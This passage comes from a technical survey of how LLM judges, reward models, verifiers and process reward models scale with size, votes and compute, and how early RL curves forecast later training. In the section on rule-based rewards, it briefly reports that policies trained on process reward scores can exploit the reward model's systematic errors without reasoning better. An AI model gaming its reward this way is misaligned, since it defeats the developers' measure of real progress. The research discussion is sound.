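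Pairwise judges compare two answers and name the better one, so ranking a larger set takes a tournament. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests a knockout, which needs 31 comparisons for 32 answers, and a full round robin, which needs 496 and gives every answer an Elo rating. When the judges chose among eight solutions to competition problems, the Elo ratings beat the knockout by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

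### Does the reasoning itself help?

Reasoning before scoring helps most on problems that take reasoning to solve. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on school mathematics and used them to choose among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. When their verifier answered "Yes" or "No" straight away, it did about as well as a scalar one, or slightly better. Most of the improvement came from writing out the check first. With the largest verifier, the share of school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The reasoning verifier's lead over the scalar one was 0.5 points on elementary mathematics and 3.1 points on college mathematics, which was much harder than its training problems.

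*Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, both trained on the same data from the same starting models. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench.

| Judge | Reasoning tasks | Difficult chat | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, verdict only | 79.5 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, reasons first | 90.0 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| 32B, verdict only | 90.9 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
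| 32B, reasons first | 98.3 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Reasoning before scoring raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by 7 to 11 points, but it lowered the small judge's accuracy on safety by 5 points and the large judge's accuracy on difficult chat by 4. The overall gain depends heavily on the mix of questions in the benchmark.

Even on questions with checkable answers, judges that reason don't always outperform scalar reward models. Liu's DeepSeek team also trained a scalar model from the same 27-billion-parameter base as their generative judge, and it scored 66.7% on such questions, compared with the judge's 59.8%. Their judge started from an ordinary chat model, while those in the table started from models already trained to reason at length, which may explain the difference.

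Longer reasoning also tends to improve accuracy. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate 14-billion-parameter judge for each of several limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens per judgement, and accuracy rose with the limit. Because each judge was trained and tested at its own limit, the curve combines the effects of training and inference. *Reward Reasoning Model* varied the limit only at grading time and found the same trend at three model sizes.

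The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) switched reasoning off in GLM-4.6, a large open model, and measured how well its rankings of answers matched the reference rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when the model checked individual instructions, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 when it judged answers as a whole.

### What voting should do, and what it does

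Suppose each judgement is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority vote over 5 judgements is then right 68% of the time, and over 25 judgements, 85% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

Measured gains are much smaller. On the average of several benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 with one sampled judgement, 70.6 with a vote over 8 and 71.0 with a vote over 32. Each doubling of the number of judgements added an average of 0.9 points up to 8, but only 0.2 from 8 to 32. These figures overstate the benefit of voting, because a single judgement scored 69.9 when the model always chose its most probable next word, only 1.1 points below the score with 32 votes. *IF-RewardBench* similarly found that the benefit levelled off beyond seven votes.

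The independence assumption fails because a judge tends to make the same mistake each time it sees the same pair of answers. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time on seven tenths of pairs and 25% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but voting makes it wrong more often on the second group.

| Votes | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
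| 25 | 85% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

Five votes look almost equally good in both columns, so a developer who stopped there could easily mistake the second case for the first.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured this effect in models that judge their own solutions. For each pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, let p be the chance that the whole procedure, with all its votes, ranks the incorrect one at least as high. They split p into two parts:

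p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which is zero only when the ranking is always right. The second is the variance, which is zero when the procedure gives the same ranking every time, whether right or wrong. In the invented example with shared errors, the squared bias makes up 53% of the error with one vote and 99% with 25 votes.

The experiments tested two models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Variance generally fell as the models spent more compute on judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. By extending the variance trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. When at least one of 128 candidate solutions was correct, even their best method sometimes failed to choose a correct one, so its success rate was on average 14.3 percentage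 points below the rate at which a correct solution was available.

Using different judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

This panel of nine judges is worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation, 0.39, could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

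### Better ways to spend the same compute

A second model can discard bad judgements before the vote. Liu's team trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgement from DeepSeek-GRM was correct, then counted only the half it rated highest. This raised the score with 32 judgements from 71.0 to 72.8. Filtering 8 judgements gave 72.0, which was also higher than the score from 32 unfiltered ones. Filtering can help where plain voting can't because it may reject a mistake that most of the judgements share.

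Buvanesh and colleagues instead put several solutions into one prompt. Their method shuffles the solutions into random groups of four, scores each group together and repeats with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the strongest alternative's. On programming, all the methods peaked at about the same level, and groups of eight increased the bias. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains from repeating judgements, using finer scoring scales and splitting a judgement into separate criteria.

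### A larger judge or more votes?

In two of the three studies that allow a comparison, a larger judge was the better use of compute. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic comparisons and tested them on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers. The other rows come from *Reward Reasoning Model*.

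| Test | Small judge, one judgement | Small judge, votes | Large judge, one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE accuracy | 8B: 59.8 | 32 votes: 61.3 | 70B: 69.6 |
| RewardBench accuracy | 7B: 82.2 | 16 votes: 84.8 | 32B: 91.2 |
| Choosing the best of 32 answers | 7B: 66.8 | 5 votes: 68.2 | 32B: 77.4 |

Compute per word is roughly proportional to a model's size, so five judgements from a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one of equal length from a 32-billion-parameter model. With compute matched this way, the larger judge scored 9 points higher. In the other two rows, the larger judge scored higher with less than a third of the smaller judge's compute. Voting did help J1's small judge on competition mathematics, where 32 votes raised its accuracy from 70.0% to 76.6%.

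In the DeepSeek results, 32 votes raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 86.0 to 88.5, comparable to a single judgement from a judge with 671 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that voting is the more efficient use of computation, because 32 passes through 27 billion parameters use more computation than one through 671 billion, especially since the larger model activates only some of its parameters for each word. The judges also came from different model families, so size was not the only difference between them.

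Differences between the starting models also complicate the J1 comparison. The 70-billion-parameter model led the 8-billion one by 10.3 points on PPE before they were trained as judges, and by 9.8 points afterwards. Nearly all of the larger judge's advantage therefore came from its starting model, which was also released later than the smaller one's.

### Can anyone forecast a larger judge?

Chen and colleagues come closest to a forecast. Their judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 73.9, 77.8 and 81.2 on three benchmarks. They fitted a straight line to the relative improvement from training at each size and extended it to hypothetical models with 3 and 72 billion parameters. They write that the results "strongly support a scaling law", but a line has two constants, so three points hardly test it. They could have tested the forecast, because the model family they used, Qwen2.5,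 includes models of both sizes.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers a wider range, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both generative and scalar judges, and the larger generative judges were also less affected by superficial features planted in the answers. The paper plots the trend but makes no forecast from it.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the Elo ratings of policies trained with their judges. In the fit, each doubling of the judge's size adds 136 points when the judge gives only a verdict and 116 when it reasons first. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six constants for 16 configurations, and its predictions can be far from the measured values even inside the fitting range. It predicts that replacing an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge with a 14-billion-parameter one would add about 90 points, but the policy's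 measured rating fell by 51.

Their results also show why forecasting a judge's accuracy might not be enough to predict how well it trains a policy. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods and the gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning. A different judge preferred the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too small a majority to settle which kind of judge trains better policies.

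Gains in a judge's accuracy may also lead to smaller gains in the policy trained on its labels. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 9 points higher than the 7-billion one on RewardBench. After DPO training, the policy that used the larger judge's labels scored 55.4 on a chat benchmark and the one that used the smaller judge's scored 53.8, a difference within the margin of error.

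### Judge more, or solve more?

Judging also competes for compute with solving. For a problem with a short answer, a system can sample many solutions and return the most common answer without any judge, a method called self-consistency. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two approaches at equal total compute, using the same underlying model to solve and to judge. They measure cost as

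C = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V the number of judgements per solution, and λ the length of a judgement relative to a solution. The fine-tuned judges wrote up to twice as much as the solver, so λ was 2. Generating one solution and judging it 32 times therefore takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions without judging them.

Judging looks efficient if the compute spent on judgements is ignored. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, judging each solution 32 times matched self-consistency while using a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues counted the compute for judgements, self-consistency did better at small budgets. The table shows the compute that judging needed, as a multiple of what self-consistency used to reach its best result.

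| Solver and judge | Problems | To match | To do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 128×, for a 3.8% gain |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 512×, for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64×, for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16×, for a 2.5% gain |

Judging can overtake choosing the most common answer once additional solutions stop making that answer more accurate, which happened at about 128 solutions for the 8-billion-parameter model. Judging then needed 4 to 64 times as much compute to match the most common answer's accuracy. With more compute than that, it did better, because a good judge can pick out a correct answer that few of the solutions reach. On the hardest level of MATH, the relative gain was as high as 30%.

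These crossover points are rough, since the MATH tests used 128 problems and a 1.7% gain is only about two of them. They also depend on the judge. A fine-tuned judge matched the performance of a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, so better judges should make judging worthwhile at smaller budgets.

For budgets large enough to make judging worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws for dividing the compute:

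best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57

best number of judgements per solution ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, the best allocation is then about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgements per solution. The fit covers up to 128 solutions and 128 judgements per solution, for one model and one set of problems. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of judgements in other models, but the researchers don't test the exponents on a larger budget.

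Self-consistency doesn't work for every task, since two essays or two long programs will almost never be identical. A system that samples several attempts at such a task needs another way to choose among them, and recent models could still gain a lot from a good choice. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. A perfect judge choosing among five attempts would raise the success rate over a single attempt by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, because it would pick a successful attempt whenever there was one.

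## How do verifiers and process reward models for mathematics scale?

Mathematics is convenient for studying how to choose among several attempts because a program can compare each final answer with a known one. Learned verifiers improve with size and with better training labels. Ranking more candidates raises accuracy at first, but eventually stops helping and can lower it. Most studies plot these trends without fitting a formula.

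### Learning from final answers

An outcome verifier estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 school problems. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on worked solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled a solution correct if it reached the known answer. A second language model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels. At test time, the generator writes 100 new solutions and the verifier selects the one it scores highest.

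Using one 6-billion-parameter model to write 100 solutions and another to score them slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so verification helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much compute as writing one with the large model.

A smaller pilot might have led the researchers to drop verification. With few training problems, it was no better than fine-tuning, probably because the verifier memorised the right answers. Verification did better only with more problems, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer than the 6-billion-parameter one. A verifier that predicted after every token also learned more slowly at first than one that predicted only after the last token, but it performed better by the end of training.

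Cobbe's team extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, if the solve rate kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved 96.7% by majority vote over eight solutions. Cobbe's team had assumed the same training recipe and the same 7,500 training problems, and developers changed both.

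Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Gao's team measured this overoptimization a year later. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of about 5 nats for 400 candidates. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved the results. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

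### Scoring each step

A process reward model gives each step t a probability p that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Training minimises the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. To rank whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one.

Suppose two people share the cost of five $12 tickets with $10 off the total. One solution has three steps: 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 10 = 50, and 50 / 2 = 25. The table compares invented scores for this solution and a competing one.

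| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Rival | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The product rule picks the first solution and the minimum rule picks the rival. The product estimates the chance that every step is correct, but it also penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.86 for three steps and 0.60 for ten, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. In practice the choice may matter little. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 78.2% of 500 competition problems were solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems.

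People can produce the labels by reading each solution and marking its steps. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo continuation, has a language model continue the solution from each step several times, perhaps eight, and checks the final answers. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label records the share that do.

Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a given step, rather than whether the step is correct. If the model succeeds only 20% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail 17% of the time, and the hard label wrongly marks the step as incorrect. If the model recovers from an incorrect step 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and the label wrongly marks the step as correct. The error rate therefore depends on the difficulty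 of the problem and on which model writes the continuations.

These labels also require a different way of combining scores. If the scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 because the problem gets easier as the solution advances, the last score already estimates the chance that the whole solution is right. The product, 0.32, would penalise the solution for its early uncertainty. Zhang's Qwen team found that the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

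### Can a large model make small experiments informative?

Lightman's team at OpenAI compared outcome and process supervision at two scales. For the large comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions. This process reward model beat both an outcome verifier and majority voting, and its lead grew as the number of candidate solutions increased, up to 1,860. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solution it ranked highest among 100 candidates was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

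This comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome verifier's training set was more than ten times larger and contained ordinary samples, whereas the step-labelled set contained mostly wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. Repeating the human labelling under matched conditions would have cost too much.

Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process reward model to label data for small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They trained three series of reward models on identical sets of solutions, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The first series learned from the large model's label for each step, the second from whether the large model accepted every step, and the third from whether the final answer was right. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's whole-solution labels also beat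 final-answer labels, probably because the large model rejected some solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

This design resembles the gold reward model that Gao's team used, but Lightman's team judged the small models by the known answers to the problems, so copying the large model's mistakes would not have improved the small models' scores. Process supervision also outperformed outcome supervision at both scales, which differed 200-fold in pretraining compute.

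Despite this agreement, the small experiments could not have forecast the large result, because they needed the finished large model to supply their labels. The design is more useful for questions that arise once the large model exists. For example, the researchers used it to estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the data 2.6 times as efficient. They based this estimate on the slopes of fitted lines, and the largest of the selected datasets fell slightly below its line. They couldn't afford to repeat the test with human labellers at full scale. As with gold reward models, the large model's labels may also be easier for small models to imitate than human labels.

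The data curves may explain why Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that outcome and process supervision gave similar accuracy on school mathematics. In Lightman's experiments, a small amount of process supervision matched a large amount of outcome supervision, and step labels had an advantage when both kinds of supervision covered the same solutions.

### What are better labels worth?

Zhang's team trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from several sources. They measured how often each model chose a correct answer from eight candidates and how well it found the first wrong step in a solution, using the ProcessBench test. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

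| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels detected errors best, although its dataset was the smallest. When used to choose among eight answers, all four models scored below a majority vote (66.2%), and the one trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels scored highest of the four. Generators often reach the right answer through a flawed step. A reward model that detects the flaw ranks that solution low, which can reduce its best-of-eight accuracy, so a model that is worse at detecting errors can score higher.

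The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. They applied the same filter to a larger collection and trained final models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model scored 69.3% on best of eight and an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, against 67.6% and 73.5 for the smaller. Making the model ten times larger therefore added 4.8 points of F1, while better data had added 33 points over the team's own Monte Carlo labels at 7 billion parameters.

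An outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 68.9% on best of eight, almost the same as the process reward model of that size. This seems to weaken the case for step labels when only the answer matters, although the two models had different training data, and the process reward model's advantage in Lightman's study grew as the number of candidates rose well beyond eight.

Verifiers that write out their checks need fewer step labels. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write step-by-step critiques of solutions, and kept 1,000 critiques, covering about 8,000 steps, whose verdicts matched human labels. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on these critiques scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a conventional verifier built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 step labels. The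 critiques were also a source of knowledge from the larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a label. The verifier also led by 8% on physics, but that test had only 86 questions.

More critiques helped further, but only when they were carefully filtered. Training on 65,000 critiques that matched every step label clearly beat training on 1,000, while training on 128,000 that matched only the final answer produced a substantially worse verifier than the 65,000 did. Khalifa and colleagues also found that averaging four critiques per solution improved a small verifier's search results by more than 5 points. *GenPRM* (2025) adds code execution to the written check and also reports gains from more compute at test time.

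Compute can replace some of the labelling too. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model labelled steps without access to the correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on those labels had an F1 of 63.9, which rose to 67.5 when the labelling model checked each solution several times and only the consistent verdicts were kept.

### Curves for size and candidates

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models from seven starting models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with model size, quickly at first and then more slowly. During training, accuracy stayed flat at first, jumped, and then rose slowly. The early part of that curve would have been a poor basis for forecasting the rest. The researchers describe both patterns from plots and don't extrapolate them.

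In *AgentV-RL* (2026), verifiers of three sizes, without special training, chose among different numbers of candidates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier | 32 candidates | 64 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.8% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| 1.7B | 64.8% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| 4B | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |

On a second benchmark, only the 4-billion-parameter verifier improved between 64 and 128 candidates, so a larger verifier seems to tolerate more candidates, much as a larger reward model tolerates more optimization. But differences of about a point are within the noise, and three sizes are too few to locate the peaks.

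*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a formula for predicting the accuracy of a panel of models that picks the most common answer. The formula uses the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong one. With 500 labelled problems, the 90% interval for the panel's accuracy is about ±1.4 points. The formula applies only to models the developer has already measured, so it can't forecast how larger models would perform.

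### The ceiling set by false positives

Some systems don't rank candidates at all. They keep generating solutions until a checker accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that wrong solutions that pass the check put a ceiling on this method at any budget. Let r be the chance that one attempt is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect attempt. If it accepts every correct one, then

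P(correct, given accepted) = r / (r + f(1 − r))

More attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't change r or f.

The researchers estimated values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming tasks. About 58% of tasks were easy, with r = 0.87, and 42% were hard, with r = 0.13. The tests accepted a quarter of the incorrect programs. Accepted programs are then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 37% of the time on hard ones. Their model gives these results for the whole set:

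| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

A stronger model that succeeds 75% of the time on its first attempt would beat this one at any budget. From the third attempt on, each attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones, because the tasks still unsolved are mostly hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

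Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed the standard ones. Programs from weaker models failed more often, and many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given. The experiments covered only code, but the formula applies to any checker that accepts or rejects each solution separately. A formal proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero and there is no ceiling.

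Ranking more candidates can reduce accuracy, as it did beyond 400 candidates on GSM8K. Combining different verifiers can help. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the best single reward model chose a correct answer to 58.4% of difficult science questions. Scoring with five prompts lowered this to 55.3%, while combining five different reward models raised it to 64.1%.

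A verifier's errors do more damage when it prunes unfinished solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-by-step search with independent sampling, using 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions produced was correct. On school problems, search guided by a process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but fell behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

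Search failed mainly because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. This accounted for 77% to 89% of failures when outcome-trained verifiers guided the search. Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but search generated about eight candidates for each one it kept, so a comparison at equal compute would make search look worse. Better labels might delay the point at which search falls behind, since their process reward models were trained on Math-Shepherd, and models trained on that data had the lowest ProcessBench score in Zhang's comparison.

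### Why rules replaced learned verifiers in training

Reinforcement learning for mathematics mostly uses problems with known answers. An outcome verifier's labels come from the same kind of answer check, so during training the verifier can at best imitate a rule that the developer already has. The rule also takes less compute to run and is harder to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process reward scores can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that process reward models reintroduce, for individual steps, the weaknesses that rule-based rewards removed for final answers.

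But a rule that checks only the final answer also rewards solutions that reach it through faulty steps. Zhang's team had people read solutions with correct answers and found that a substantial share contained errors, with a larger share on harder problems. Learned verifiers don't yet catch these errors reliably. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, the team's 72-billion-parameter model found the error 58.1% of the time, and every process reward model they tested from other developers did so less than 50% of the time.

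Checking final answers may still help train better step checkers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeds, and finds that its written checks of individual steps also improve.

Developers still need learned verifiers when they deploy a model on problems with unknown answers and when they train one on tasks that no simple rule can grade. *LongR* (2026) trains policies to reason over long documents, and part of the reward comes from a verifier, a fixed language model that estimates how much information the policy has gained. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier with a 4-billion one raised the average score from 34.6 to 36.2, and a 32-billion one raised it only to 36.8. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the same two changes added 0.3 and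 0.6 points, so how large a verifier is worth using may depend on the policy it trains.

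## Can the first part of an RL run predict the rest?

The first part of a stable RL run can predict the rest on problems with checkable answers, at least up to about twice the compute used for the forecast. The main evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train language models and fitted an S-shaped curve to each run. A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) found that a different curve sometimes forecasts better, and that forecasts are less accurate on tasks unlike the training problems.

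### An S-shaped curve for the pass rate

Khatri's team ran most of their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model and checked some results on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Nearly all the training problems came from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In a standard update, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 48 problems, and a program rewarded those that reached the known result.

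The researchers held back 1,000 problems for testing. After every 100 updates, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of them, and the share of correct answers, called the pass rate, became one point on the curve. The formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, A − R₀. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point and how long the last part of the gain takes. The table shows the share of the total gain a run has made, for two values of B.

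| Compute | B = 1.7 | B = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 76% | 68% |
| 4 × C_mid | 91% | 82% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 92% |

The largest run had a B of 1.70. The lowest B among the large runs was 1.09, for the code problems in a run that mixed mathematics with code. At that B, a run needs about 36 times C_mid to achieve 98% of its gain.

### Fitting three numbers to a noisy run

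R₀ is measured, which leaves A, B and C_mid to fit. Fitting all three at once was difficult, so the researchers used a grid search over A and C_mid. They tried every A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of these 7,100 pairs they found the best B, then kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that time and only later follows the S-curve. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, but it hardly matters for stable runs. For the largest run, when the fitted data ended at 50,000 GPU-hours, A was 0.645 whether they began at 0, 1,500 or 5,000. Fitting the whole run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, gave 0.655.

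Reinforcement learning results also vary between runs with the same settings. The researchers measured this variation by training the same model three times with their final recipe. The fitted asymptote A varied by at most 0.015, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02 and treat two recipes as equal if their asymptotes differ by less than that. However, the margin comes from three runs of one unusually stable recipe, and a less stable recipe probably needs a wider margin.

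*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), from another group, fits the same curve and finds it similarly stable. It measures compute by the number of answers a model generates. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted asymptote by 1.6%, and randomly removing half the data 100 times gave asymptotes with a standard deviation of 1.1%. The paper still treats the fits as a supplement to long runs when comparing algorithms, not a replacement for them.

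### The test at 100,000 GPU-hours

The main test used the 8-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results from the next 50,000 stayed close to the forecast. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. Forecasts made from half the compute were also accurate in smaller runs with longer answers, different batch sizes, and a mixture of mathematics and code.

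These results are good, but the main test was easier than its size suggests. According to the fitted curve (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the 8-billion-parameter run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, that is a rise of only about three percentage points, so a forecast of no further change would have been wrong by about that much at most. Scout's test was somewhat harder, because its curve predicted a rise from 90% to 98% of the total gain, or up to six points.

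The forecast could still have failed, and a power law fitted to the same data did much worse. Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, which here would be

R = A − D / C^B

where D is another fitted constant. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, this formula gave A = 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly every time. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The power law found the right level only when the researchers fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and by then much of the compute is already gone.

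The two formulas give similar values late in a run but not early. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve is close to a power law, with the share of the gain approximately 1 − (C_mid/C)^B. For B = 1.7 and C at four times C_mid, this approximation gives 90.5% and the S-curve gives 91.3%. At C_mid, the approximation gives 0% and the S-curve gives 50%. The fitted data began well below C_mid, so fitting the power law to the early points distorted its constants, including A.

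A forecast like this is useful for deciding when to stop training. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the developer could have used it to predict that doubling the compute would add at most three points on problems of this kind.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues cared more about choosing a recipe than about any single forecast. They tested changes to a standard recipe one at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and kept those that raised A. If a change didn't affect A, they checked whether it made training more efficient. A developer can make up for slow training by training longer, but, as Khatri and colleagues noted in slides for a 2026 conference, longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

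One of the largest improvements came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some chips generate answers and others update the model, and the two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in both groups reduced this mismatch.

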